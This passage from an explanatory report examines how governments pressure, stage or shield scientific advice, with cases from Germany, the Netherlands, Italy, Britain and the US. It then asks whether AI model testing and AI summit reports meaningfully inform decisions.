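According to Schreyer, Schaade told a court that the risk level was "normative" and part of managing the epidemic. There is a good argument for this view, because the number of infections is a finding, but calling the risk "high" or "very high" also depends on how much harm people should tolerate. The National Research Council's 1983 committee recognised that policy affects risk assessment in much the same way. In late February 2022 Germany was recording well over 100,000 infections a day, and a minister could reasonably worry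 that lowering the level would make people less careful.

But if the risk level was partly a political judgement, the ministry should have announced it in its own name, or at least disclosed its part in the decision. Instead, the public took it as the view of the country's leading experts on infectious disease. The decision had the authority of a scientific finding, and the minister did not have to defend it as his own.

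The institute published the 2020–21 minutes almost without redactions in May 2024, according to *RKI-Protokolle zu Corona weitestgehend ungeschwärzt veröffentlicht*. A parliamentary inquiry into the pandemic later listed Lauterbach and Wieler among its experts for a session in March 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 18. Sitzung* (2026).

### Pressure on Dutch researchers

Pressure on a draft may consist only of emails about wording, and outsiders usually learn of it only if someone complains. In the Netherlands, a complaint came from a researcher at the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre, which does its own studies and commissions others from universities. The researcher, Marianne van Ooyen, said the ministry's policy officials had interfered in research on drugs. The television programme *Nieuwsuur* broadcast the story in December 2017.

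The minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, set up three independent commissions in February 2018 (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2018). One examined the soundness of the drugs research, including a 2013 report on restricting cannabis-selling coffee shops to club members and residents. Another examined relations between the WODC and policy officials more generally, and a third examined how the ministry had handled Van Ooyen's complaint.

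*De melding terecht*, by WODC Commissie III, was the first inquiry report to appear and found that the ministry had handled the complaint badly. The inquiry into drugs research judged the studies reliable. In January 2019 the Onderzoekscommissie WODC II (2019), which looked beyond drugs, concluded that officials had improperly influenced some research.

The inquiries confirmed improper pressure at the WODC and found that the ministry had failed the employee who reported it, but they did not confirm that the pressure had made the drugs studies unreliable. Van Ooyen rejected the favourable verdict on those studies. According to an MP's question in Van Nispen and Grapperhaus (2018), *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, she said she could not accept so much dishonesty and felt the report was a further blow to her.

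A study can be sound even if officials pressed the researchers improperly. The researchers may have refused, or accepted a change of emphasis that left every sentence true. An inquiry can check whether the pressure changed the study by comparing the drafts with the published text, unless officials changed the question before the work began.

*Verbreding van het perspectief*, a report by an independent adviser about a year and a half later, noted that the press and parliament had largely moved on from the affair, but the ministry's staff were still dealing with the consequences.

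### How common is pressure?

The German and Dutch cases became known because somebody complained or leaked documents, so they cannot show how often governments put pressure on researchers. Surveys give a better idea, although they depend on what researchers remember and are willing to admit.

For *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014), students and staff at the London School of Economics emailed a survey to 357 academics who had evaluated policies for British government departments, and 204 (57 per cent) responded. For their most recent report, 33 per cent of respondents said the department had asked for one or two substantial changes, and 19 per cent said it had asked for more. The survey defined a substantial change as one affecting how readers would interpret the findings or how much weight they would give them.

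Of the 89 academics whose reactions the survey recorded, 74 per cent reached a compromise, 20 per cent made the requested changes and 5 per cent made none. One academic described an official who demanded a set of figures four days before the final report was due, apparently expecting them to make the programme look better. When they did not, he wanted them taken out. The academic refused, and then received four or five emails or calls a day from the department. The figures were eventually removed from the executive summary, which is probably the only part a busy minister would read.

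The survey found no clear link between requests for changes and reports that supported the policy. Of the academics who compromised, 52 per cent wrote supportive reports, compared with 46 per cent of those who had received no request. LSE GV314 Group and Page took this as a sign that academics resisted pressure. But departments have more reason to ask for changes when a report is critical. If the reports they wanted changed started out harsher than average, compromise may have softened them considerably and left them about as supportive as the rest.

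There was a much clearer difference according to who wrote the research questions.

| Who wrote the questions | Number of academics | Share whose reports supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The academics | 43 | 23% |
| The department | 80 | 50% |
| Both together | 44 | 57% |

This does not prove that departments chose questions to get favourable answers, since they may have written precise questions for established programmes that they had good reason to think were working, and left academics to define the questions for less promising ones. But some respondents said officials deliberately steered their research, which can produce a favourable report without officials asking anyone to change a finding. Officials replaced one team's entire sample of case studies so that people sympathetic to the policy were more likely to appear in it, and prevented another team from using a realistic comparison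 group.

Several of the academics said that the officials who managed research tried to protect it from colleagues responsible for policy. But only 4 per cent of the academics agreed that ministers would act on social research that contradicted the ministers' own views.

The survey covered only academics because none of the commercial researchers the group initially approached replied. Academics also have a reason to exaggerate their resistance, since their reputations depend on it.

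In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers around the world about trials of ways to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. They identified 208 trials and got responses about 104. Of the 98 researchers who answered the questions about suppression, 18 per cent said a funder had tried to suppress or alter the trial's findings. The most common form, which 9 per cent reported, was reluctance to publish results the funder considered unfavourable.

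Half the researchers did not respond, so the true figure for these trials could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if none of them had experienced suppression, to 59 per cent, if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but researchers who had fallen out with a funder might have been especially keen to respond or especially afraid to.

Among researchers funded by ordinary government agencies, such as health departments, 28 per cent reported suppression, compared with 19 per cent of those with grants from dedicated research agencies and none of those with industry or charitable funding. The groups were too small for these differences to mean much.

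The sample also included only published trials, so it missed any that funders had kept from being published. A survey like this therefore finds less suppression when suppression succeeds more often. Suppose funders put pressure on 30 out of 100 trials and prevent 10 of those from being published. A survey of the other 90 would find pressure on 20, or 22 per cent, even if everyone replied honestly.

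McCrabb and colleagues cite other surveys with broadly similar results. In one, 21 per cent of Australian public health researchers reported that a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in five and a half years. In another, 24 per cent of Canadian federal scientists said somebody had asked them in the past five years to leave findings out of a report. In a survey of Australian ecologists, 34 per cent of those in government reported suppression, compared with 5 per cent of those at universities, which suggests that government employees face more pressure. These surveys asked different questions over different periods, so their results cannot be combined into a single rate.

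### Self-censorship

A researcher who expects a finding to annoy a ministry may leave it out without being asked, and there may be no earlier draft that includes it. The researcher may not think of this as self-censorship, since leaving out an awkward result can feel like tact or like concentrating on what the client needs. If a survey asks whether the ministry applied pressure, the researcher can truthfully answer no.

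The minutes of the Robert Koch Institute contain a rare written record of something similar. According to the same Bundestag paper, in one entry the scientists recommended lowering the risk level first to "high" rather than straight to "moderate", for strategic reasons and with the health ministry in mind. They were adjusting their proposal to what they thought the ministry would accept. The entry is ambiguous, because a gradual reduction could also have been sensible public health policy.

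LSE GV314 Group and Page looked for indirect signs of self-censorship, which they called "docility". They reasoned that if researchers learned to please departments, officials would come to trust the experienced ones and supervise them less. Of the 103 academics with more than five government contracts, 84 per cent did not report too much contact with officials, compared with 71 per cent of the 21 on their first contract. Docility would produce this pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant and amounts to fewer than three of the 21 newcomers.

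Even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret, because experienced researchers need less supervision anyway. They are also a selected group. One respondent refused to work for a department with a bad reputation, and an academic whose first report annoyed officials may never get a second contract. The most experienced contractors may therefore include many whose honest views already suit the government and who never had to censor themselves.

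The survey also found that about 42 per cent of academics who reported little or no pressure wrote supportive reports. Some of them must have been evaluating policies that worked. Others may have written what they thought the department wanted, but their answers do not show which ones did.

Comparing finished studies can point to bias even if nobody admits to it. If evaluations paid for by the department responsible for a policy are consistently more favourable than independent evaluations of the same policy, something is probably biasing one group. Vaganay (2014), in *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?*, notes that research on clinical trials has consistently shown that sponsorship by an interested party can lead to overestimates of a treatment's effect. This comparison is difficult for government policies, because a policy may have only one evaluation. Among 215 published British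 reports, LSE GV314 Group and Page found that 62 per cent of those by government researchers were positive, compared with 52 per cent of those by academics. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups had not evaluated the same policies.

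## When is scientific advice only theatre?

Policy theatre is an advisory process that displays scientific scrutiny even though no finding the experts could reach would change the decision. The experts may be honest and their findings correct, and the government has no need to press them to change findings that cannot affect what it does. In two well-documented cases, officials planned how to use the experts' findings before the experts had produced them. One was a meeting of Italian scientists before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, and the other was a climate report for the US energy department in 2025. AI model testing and reports for AI summits are harder to judge, because outsiders rarely know whether a decision was still open when the findings arrived.

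### Theatre and honest rejection

Scientists' estimates can affect a minister's decision even when she rejects their recommendation, so a rejection doesn't prove that the advice was only theatre. Suppose scientists estimate that a new virus will kill 1 in 1,000 of the people it infects, and recommend closing schools. The minister keeps them open because she thinks closure would do children too much harm, but she would have closed them if the estimate had been 1 in 100.

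Now suppose her successor closes the schools, as his scientists recommend, but had already decided to do so whatever the death rate. His consultation was theatre, even though he followed the advice. How often a government follows its advisers is therefore a poor measure of their influence.

Nobody can directly observe what a minister would have done if the finding had been different. The indirect evidence includes what officials wrote to each other before they received the finding, when they committed money or made promises, and whether their reasons for rejecting a finding show that they understood it.

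### What governments want from experts

Officials may want research for reasons other than making a better decision. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguished three uses, and Boswell developed the argument in a 2009 book on European immigration policy:

- instrumental: to decide what to do, or do it better
- substantiating: to support a position the organisation already holds
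- legitimising: to make the organisation look competent, which helps it keep its budget and its responsibilities

Boswell's 2008 article suggested how outsiders could tell these uses apart. When officials want to improve a decision, they help choose the research topics and study the results closely, but have no particular reason to publicise this. When they are defending a position, they choose disputed topics and publicise the results that support it. An organisation that wants to look competent publicises its use of research, even if its decision-makers take little interest in the results.

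Boswell's main example was the European Commission's department for immigration and asylum. National governments carried out most of the policy, so people judged the department by its proposals rather than by their effects, which gave it a strong reason to display expertise. Boswell chose the department because it was a favourable case for her theory, and called the study a "plausibility probe". The study shows that governments can use research in this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

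Only the instrumental use of advice requires a decision that is still open, but the other two uses are not always theatre. A government that chose a policy on good evidence may later want a report to defend it. Officials who commission research to support their position sometimes learn that they were wrong.

If officials publicise research most when they want it for show, as Boswell's signs suggest, a confidential briefing may have more influence than a published report. This complicates the case for openness. Publishing a finding lets outsiders check it, but does not show that anybody used it.

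Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Boswell (2020) wrote in *The return of the expert* that expertise was also attractive as an "insurance policy", since ministers could blame the scientific advice if the government's strategy failed.

### Backstage

Honest advice also involves a good deal of stagecraft. Hilgartner (2000), in *Science on Stage*, treated expert advice as a form of drama and compared three reports on diet and health by committees of the US National Academy of Sciences. One report was very influential, another attracted heavy criticism, and the Academy never released the third. In *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, a summary of the book in Times Higher Education, he wrote that advisory bodies manage what their audiences see and keep other activities "backstage". Readers see a finished report in a single voice, but not the early drafts or the arguments among its authors.

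Concealing deliberations can be useful because it lets experts change their minds without embarrassment. The UN panel on AI settled its members' differences before presenting one text, and that alone does not make its report theatre. But concealment also makes theatre hard to detect, because a sham inquiry can have members as distinguished and press conferences as serious as those of a real one. The L'Aquila meeting and the energy department's report are unusually easy to examine because court cases exposed much of what happened in private.

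### The L'Aquila meeting

Small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months, with more than 100 in March 2009 alone. Giampaolo Giuliani, an amateur seismologist, was predicting a strong earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method seismologists did not accept. On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks, but a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon.

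Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) includes translated parts of the call from the court papers. Bertolaso rebuked Stati for the announcement, because nobody could promise that there would be no more earthquakes. He then told her that members of the national Major Risks Committee would meet in L'Aquila as "more of a media move", because "we want to reassure and calm people". He also told her the scientists would say that 100 tremors were better than silence because they released energy, so the big earthquake would never come.

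The meeting took place the next evening and lasted an hour. Six scientists and engineers attended, along with Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, and local officials. The scientists and engineers had been invited to provide a careful analysis of the tremors. According to the minutes, the scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, the committee's deputy president, added that L'Aquila was in an earthquake zone and would have a big earthquake sooner or later. He said the only defence was to strengthen buildings and plan better. Stati thanked the scientists for statements that would allow her to "reassure the public".

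Television viewers heard something much more comforting in an interview De Bernardinis had given before the scientists met. He said that there was no danger, that the scientific community considered the steady release of energy favourable, and that people would do better to drink a glass of the local wine than to worry. Bertolaso had described the same theory about the release of energy on the telephone the day before.

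At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, after two smaller shocks earlier that night, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, explains that local people traditionally left their homes after a strong tremor in case a worse one followed. Prosecutors argued that some victims had stayed indoors because De Bernardinis had reassured them.

### Who was convicted of what

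In October 2012 a judge in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and the six scientists of manslaughter and causing injury, and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* shows from the written judgment that the judge blamed them for assessing the risk badly and for reassuring people. Many scientists wrongly believed that he had punished them for failing to predict the earthquake. He accepted that nobody could have predicted it, but reasoned that scientists therefore could not rule one out either.

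The appeal court cleared all six scientists in November 2014. It examined what each person had said and found the scientists' opinions correct and not reassuring. It also held that informing the public was the job of the civil protection authorities. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction because he had given false reassurance and had made scientific claims without being an expert and before hearing from the experts. It cut his sentence to two years.

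Italy's highest court upheld both outcomes on 20 November 2015. The only person whose conviction stood was therefore a government official, because the courts found that his careless public statements had led to deaths and injuries. Bertolaso was tried separately, and ANSA's *Bertolaso acquitted in L'Aquila quake trial* (2016) reported that he was acquitted of manslaughter in September 2016.

Crispi thinks even the remaining conviction is doubtful. De Bernardinis had told viewers he was speaking as an operations manager, not as a scientist, and the court focused on whether he could foresee that people would feel reassured rather than whether he could foresee their deaths.

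The courts were deciding whether particular people's negligence had caused deaths, not whether the meeting was theatre. Bertolaso's call is strong evidence that it was, because he described both the purpose of the meeting and its message in advance. It is less clear how much the scientists knew. The appeal court found no proof that they knew of a plan to make a public statement, but Barberi and another of the six, Mauro Dolce, each telephoned Bertolaso that night to say that the meeting "went as instructed". Imperiale and Vanclay call the meeting a "political stunt" and suggest that the scientists were stooges. The evidence supports the view that Bertolaso intended a stunt, and it raises real doubts about the two callers, but there is little evidence against the other four.

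A scientist can also take part in theatre without saying anything false. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey approved of the appeal verdict, but told Physics World (*L'Aquila verdict quashed*) that scientists should take responsibility for how others communicate their information.

### The energy department's climate report

In March 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, set up a Climate Working Group of five researchers known for their criticism of mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. That spring the White House also dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment.

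The group worked to the timetable of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wanted to repeal its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases. Emails later disclosed in court show how closely the group's work was connected to the repeal. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes several of them. The fund, a campaign group that sued the government, chose the most damaging emails, but it quotes the officials directly.

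On 19 April an energy department appointee told the five that their task was to update the science relevant to the EPA's finding. The EPA wanted the report to carry the energy department's name. Five days later the appointee expected a new "interim/rushed" deadline from the EPA, and wrote that the agency would "wait for this work and include it in its rulemaking". The five delivered their report in May, about two months after Wright had formed the group. The EPA's July proposal to repeal the finding cited the report 22 times.

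More than 85 scientists soon published a long rebuttal accusing the five of citing research selectively and misrepresenting some of it. After a six-week review, the National Academies also disagreed with the five.

The authors defended their independence in the report's preface, saying they had taken the job on condition that no official, including Wright, would have editorial control, and that the government had kept its promise. They acknowledged that the short timetable had prevented a comprehensive review, and said they had concentrated on serious research that the major assessments had neglected or played down. The department also invited public comments on the report.

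Parts of this defence are convincing. Informed critics can find mistakes that a consensus has missed, and a report on neglected evidence can be useful if readers know what it leaves out. None of the emails that the Environmental Defense Fund highlighted contains an order to reach a particular conclusion, and its lawyers had a strong reason to point out any such order they found.

But Wright had little need to control the text because he had chosen the authors. Even if one in five qualified experts shared the group's general view, five chosen at random would all share it only once in 3,125 times (0.2⁵). Governments do not and should not choose committees at random, but the figure shows how little five people's agreement means when a minister has picked them for their opinions.

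The repeal may not have depended on the report. On 21 April a member of the group circulated an essay and called it a good explanation of why the administration might want to act without a scientific paper. The member wrote that it would be harder to argue that newer science had invalidated the 2009 finding. The EPA finalized the repeal in February 2026, mainly on the legal ground that Congress had not given it the power to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change. In Boswell's terms, the government had used the report to substantiate a position it already held.

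### What the court decided

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the federal law on advisory committees, which requires open proceedings and a fair balance of views. The government argued that the law did not apply because the five had only exchanged facts and information. Judge William Young rejected this argument on 17 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025), but refused to issue an emergency order against the group. He reasoned that the plaintiffs had already commented on the report and could challenge any final regulation based on it.

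The energy department had by then disbanded the group. The Justice Department later stopped contesting the claim that the government had broken the law, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. Young ordered the energy department to hand over the records, and his final judgment, on 30 January 2026, declared that the department and Wright had violated the law. The group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

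The ruling was narrower than some people celebrating it suggested. Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* notes that Young considered the plaintiffs' injury remedied once they had the records. He also dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the energy department had broken this law. He did not rule on the science, and the report stayed on government websites.

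### Four tests

Four questions can help an outsider judge whether an advisory process is theatre. The two AI columns describe the usual case.

| | L'Aquila meeting | Energy department report | Voluntary AI model testing | Reports for AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the finding have gone the other way? | Yes, but officials had already chosen the message | Very unlikely, given the authors | Yes | Yes |
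| Was the decision still open? | No, the official had already reassured the public | Probably not | Sometimes for repairs, unclear for release | Unclear |
| Can outsiders read the finding? | Not in full before the earthquake | Yes, after months of secrecy | Only selected parts | Yes |
| Must anyone answer it? | No | The EPA had to answer comments on its proposal | Usually not | No |

Scientific advice is theatre if only one finding was possible or the decision had already been made. Advice can fail the other two tests, publication and a duty to respond, and still be genuine. For example, a prime minister may change her mind because of a secret briefing that nobody has to answer in public. Publication and a duty to respond matter because they make theatre easier to expose and findings more embarrassing to ignore.

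The energy department's report shows why the tests should not be added up into a score. The report was public, and the law required the EPA to consider objections to the proposal that cited it. These protections were real, but they came after Wright had chosen its authors.

### AI model testing

Voluntary testing of AI models clearly passes the first test, because outside testers have often found flaws. If a company repairs a flaw they find before releasing a model, the decision about what to repair was open, even if the release date stays the same. The evidence that the decision to release is open is weaker. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without Apollo Research's assessment, and Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access. These examples show that outside testing is not always a condition of release, but they do not show that a bad result would have made no difference.

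A company could largely show whether a government test influenced its model's release by publishing when it set the release date, when it received each result and what it changed afterwards. Without this information, a test that led engineers to rebuild a safeguard can look the same as one the company wanted mainly so it could say the government had tested its model.

Governments' own use of the results is equally hard to trace. The American centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to withdraw Anthropic's models in June 2026. Transformer reported that the British institute has more influence because it feeds its work into regulation and works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. That sounds like instrumental use, though Transformer did not identify a decision that the institute's findings changed.

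### Reports for AI summits

Reports timed for AI summits also do well on the first test, and anyone can read them, but the decision they are supposed to inform is much harder to identify. Diplomats usually negotiate most of a summit's declaration before the leaders arrive. A report published a few days before a summit, as the UN panel's was for the Geneva meeting, can give speakers something to quote but has little chance of changing the agreed text.

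To find out whether the report changed the declaration, a researcher would need drafts from before and after diplomats saw the findings, and governments seldom release them. Even an unchanged declaration would not prove that the report was theatre. Officials may have seen drafts of the report months earlier, and ministries and parliaments that had no part in the summit may use it for years. The host government gains prestige either way, which is a legitimising use in Boswell's sense, but the science can still be honest and somebody may later act on it.

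### Can a ceremony bind a government later?

One objection to calling any published advice theatre is that publication puts its findings on record. Even if ministers commission a report for show, opponents, judges or their own successors may quote it years later. The letter from the AI Security Institute's directors supported Burnham's policy when he had it published, but if he or a later prime minister decides to relax controls on AI, critics can quote its warnings and ask what has changed.

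Even a report written by hand-picked authors can be useful to its sponsor's opponents. The energy department's five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the climate, and a future administration could cite them against anyone who denies it. The emails about their work are also on record, which will make it harder for a government to present the report as an impartial review.

Advice can be theatre for one decision and still have a real effect on a later one, as the objection says, so it is safer to apply the label to a particular use of advice than to a whole institution. A scientist who suspects that a minister has already decided may still have good reason to take part, as long as somebody will publish an honest finding.

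But a later effect doesn't help people who have to act now, and a false reassurance can mislead people for as long as it circulates. The formal minutes of the meeting include Barberi's warning that L'Aquila would have a big earthquake sooner or later, but they are dated 6 April 2009, the day of the earthquake. If the department had published the warning on 31 March, residents could have compared it with De Bernardinis's statement that there was no danger.

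## Which institutional rules protect findings, and do they work?

Rules that stop ministers from rewriting or withholding reports have worked fairly well. They work less well against a government that chooses the questions, replaces the experts or cuts the budget. The British and American AI institutes have almost none of these rules, although the Dutch government wrote some of them for in-house institutes much like them.

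### Bans on instructing researchers

The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, is an agency of the health ministry. Article 5 of the law on the institute bars the minister from instructing the director-general on research methods or on how to report the results (Staatsblad, 1996). The institute's supervisory committee describes its legal task as guarding RIVM's scientific standard and independence, and it reports publicly every year (Commissie van Toezicht RIVM, 2026).

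This rule blocks the kind of pressure that Germany's Robert Koch Institute faced in 2022, when the health ministry rejected a lower risk level. But a minister could have argued that a risk level is a policy judgement and so falls outside a ban that covers research results. Such a ban works best if scientists and officials agree beforehand which statements count as findings.

The Dutch law leaves much of the agenda with the government, because ministers must approve the institute's multi-year programme. They also control most of the money. In a briefing that the health ministry released, RIVM said that 95 per cent of its commissions come from ministries. In an August 2020 letter, the director-general told the ministry that the institute needed extra money for its basic expertise to keep advising with enough independence (RIVM, 2020). Two years later an official review, Rijksoverheid's *Doorlichting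 RIVM 2022* (2022), noted that more of the institute's effort had gone into current issues and commissions. Ministries have more reason to pay for answers they need this month than for measurements that scientists will need in ten years.

The ban on instructions also did not stop officials from reading drafts, and an official's question about one sentence can have much the same effect as an instruction. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Dutch health ministry received draft advice from the Outbreak Management Team, the experts who advised the cabinet. Health minister Ernst Kuipers told parliament in Ministerie van VWS's *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2023) that the ministry no longer received these drafts and that it sent parliament the final advice as soon as it arrived.

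Kuipers was answering a motion on whether RIVM should become a separate public body outside the ministry. He rejected the change, partly because parliament can question a minister only about the powers the minister holds, so moving the institute out would weaken democratic control. He added that the change would be expensive and that the ministries would still commission the institute's work. The last point is the most persuasive, since a new legal form would not have changed who paid. His letter also cited the supervisory committee's finding that RIVM protected its independence well in 2021, and the committee's concern about funding for RIVM's scientific base.

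The Netherlands has a fuller set of rules for its three planning bureaus, which study the economy (CPB), the environment (PBL) and society (SCP). All three are parts of ministries. The prime minister set out the rules in Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingen voor de Planbureaus* (2012), and they deal with most of the five powers:

- Ministers may not give instructions on research methods or on the content of reports.
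- The director sets the yearly work programme after consulting ministers and an outside committee, though the responsible minister may, within reason, name work that it must include.
- The bureau publishes its results, except for confidential work such as costing an opposition party's ideas.
- At least 80 per cent of the work is paid for from a fixed budget that does not depend on particular commissions.

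PBL describes these directives more as guarantees of the bureaus' independence than as instructions to them. The directives also set out openly what the minister may ask for, so a researcher can tell a proper request for a study from an improper request for a particular answer.

However, the directives have gaps. They are an order of the prime minister, so a later prime minister can change them without a vote in parliament. Directors are hired and dismissed under ordinary civil service rules, and according to the explanatory notes, the funding rule does not protect a bureau from cuts. When parliament asks for a study, the finished report goes first to the minister, who must forward it at once and unaltered. According to Tweede Kamer papers, members of the liberal VVD party asked why the bureau could not send it to both at the same time. Even if the minister's head start is short, it gives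 the ministry time to prepare a reply before anybody else has read the report.

The directives also cover only the three bureaus. Their explanatory notes classify the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre where officials improperly influenced some studies, as a departmental knowledge centre instead. Rathenau Instituut's *Met gepaste afstand* (2018) later examined how independence was safeguarded at nine Dutch government research institutes, at the request of the institutes' network. CPB (2018), the economic bureau's own account of its safeguards, starts from the premise that independent research depends on researchers' attitudes and on a culture in which they discuss dilemmas. A ban helps researchers who want to refuse an order, but it doesn't stop a researcher from choosing to please the ministry.

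Among the AI bodies, only the European Union's scientific panel has a comparable rule in law, which bars its members from taking instructions from anyone. Members of the UN panel promise something similar. The staff of the British and American institutes have no such protection.

### Open committees

The United States relies more on openness. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a committee that advises the government must have a charter and a fairly balanced membership. It must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and make its papers available. These requirements make it hard for a government to choose a one-sided group in secret and present its report as neutral.

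Courts do enforce the act, but usually after the fact. It was the basis for the rulings against Kennedy's new vaccine committee and the energy department's climate group. By the time of the ruling on the climate group, the group had disbanded and the government had used its report. The act's balance requirement is also vague, and judges have often been reluctant to decide which points of view a committee should include.

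A government can also avoid the act by keeping outsiders off the formal list of members. In 2001 an energy task force led by Vice-President Dick Cheney met company executives in private. A federal appeals court held in 2005 that a committee of officials only is exempt, even if outsiders take part in its discussions, as long as they have no vote or veto. By that reasoning, an AI task force of officials could consult the companies in private without breaking the act.

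An agency can also get around the act by changing who is eligible to serve. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, saying they had a conflict of interest. The rule excluded many academics but not industry employees. Courts rejected it in 2020, more than two years after it had begun to change the committees.

The act covers the president's science council, PCAST, so the public should be able to attend at least part of its discussion of AI risks and read many of its papers. It does not cover the American AI testing centre, whose scientists are government employees.

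### Principles for ministers and advisers

After David Nutt's dismissal in 2009, the British government agreed to principles for dealing with its outside scientific advisers, which it published in March 2010 and referred to in the Ministerial Code. Advisers may publish their research and speak publicly about their advice, even when it conflicts with government policy. They should make clear in what capacity they are speaking and respect ministers' right to weigh other considerations. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair first, and should explain the decision publicly.

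These principles would have settled part of the argument about Nutt's lecture, because they clearly allowed an adviser to say that cannabis did less harm than the law implied. They also partly supported Johnson's side, because they included a rule that ministers and advisers should not undermine mutual trust. That wording is so loose that a minister could use it against almost any outspoken adviser. The principles have no independent enforcer, so a scientist who believes a minister has broken them can only complain or resign.

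The principles had mixed results in later disputes over drugs. In 2023 the drugs council advised against controlling nitrous oxide under the main drugs law, and ministers banned it anyway. They gave their reasons, which included antisocial behaviour, and nobody lost a job for disagreeing, so the principles worked roughly as intended. But although ministers cannot easily dismiss critics, they can still avoid appointing them. In 2019 the criminologist Alex Stevens resigned from the council because ministers had blocked a candidate whose social media posts criticised government drug policy.

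The 2010 principles do not apply to government-employed scientists, so AI Security Institute staff can rely only on the Civil Service Code.

### Release dates fixed in advance

Statistics offices set the publication date for a figure before anyone knows what the figure will be. If the office has announced that the jobs figures will appear at 9.30 on a certain Tuesday, a minister cannot delay a bad figure until after an election without everyone noticing. The rule also protects against early release. In December 2008 Downing Street published favourable provisional figures on knife crime against the advice of statisticians. Michael Scholar, who chaired the new UK Statistics Authority, publicly called the release "premature, irregular and selective", and the government apologised.

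A second rule limits who may see the figures early. In 2008 the British government cut ministers' early access to official statistics to 24 hours. Officials said ministers needed the time to prepare accurate answers to the press. Critics replied that early access let ministers put out their own interpretation first and raised the risk of leaks to traders. The Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access to its figures in July 2017, but other departments may still show their own statistics to ministers a day ahead.

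The American rules date from 1985. Agencies publish a calendar of release dates for the main economic figures. The president receives the figures through his economic advisers shortly before the public does, and officials are supposed to say nothing about them until an hour after the release. In June 2018 Trump wrote online that he was looking forward to the employment figures, 69 minutes before they came out. He did not disclose a number, but traders correctly guessed that the figures were good because he had drawn attention to them, and interest rates in the bond market moved within minutes.

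Release rules protect the date of publication, but not the people who produce the figures or the funding for their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak jobs figures on schedule in August 2025, and Trump fired its commissioner the same day. That autumn, a government shutdown interrupted the bureau's surveys, and the bureau never published an unemployment rate for October.

No AI institute has a rule like this, although one would be fairly easy to write. An institute could promise to publish a summary of every completed assessment within, say, 60 days, whichever company or country made the model. It could leave out dangerous details and say that it had. The American centre finished its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, so short intervals are feasible. A fixed interval would prevent delay. It would also let outsiders notice if reports on American models stopped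 appearing, but only if the institute announced each test when it began, and companies with unreleased models might object to that.

### A duty to respond

Britain's Climate Change Committee, a statutory body created in 2008, advises on emissions limits and reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year. The government must respond by 15 October. If ministers set a carbon budget, a five-year limit on emissions, that differs from the committee's recommendation, they must publish their reasons.

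Ministers therefore cannot make the advice disappear by ignoring it. Under several prime ministers, they accepted the level the committee recommended for the fourth, fifth and sixth carbon budgets. This is weak evidence of the committee's influence, since ministers might have chosen similar limits anyway. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) provides somewhat better evidence. It draws on parliamentary debates and interviews with people involved in climate policy, and finds that politicians of different parties used the committee's analysis as a trusted source.

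Governments can reply to advice on time and still do little about it. In July 2024 the Climate Change Committee reported that credible plans covered only about a third of the emission cuts needed to meet Britain's 2030 target, even though governments had been required to reply to its advice for fifteen years. The duty to reply also does not protect the committee itself. After Lord Deben left as chairman in June 2023, the committee had only an interim chair for about two years. In October 2025 the leader of the opposition, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act that established both the committee and the duty to reply.

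Neither the British nor the American government has to respond to its AI institute's findings. Burnham answered the directors' letter within a day, but he did so voluntarily. A duty to respond would also have required him to answer a letter that criticised his policy, and critics could have compared his reply with the evidence. The duty would need to apply to public findings, or to a public summary of secret ones, because nobody outside government can check a reply to a confidential report.

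### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Until 2010 the British Treasury forecast the economy and the public finances itself, which allowed a chancellor to make a budget appear to balance by assuming strong growth. That year the chancellor, George Osborne, transferred the job to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which Parliament made a statutory body in 2011. The OBR is the best protected body described here. The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss any of the three people who lead it. The law gives them complete discretion over how they forecast and a right to the government information they need.

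The law also requires the OBR to forecast the effects of the government's actual policies and bars it from examining alternatives. This keeps the OBR out of arguments between the parties, but voters cannot learn from its forecasts whether another policy would have worked better.

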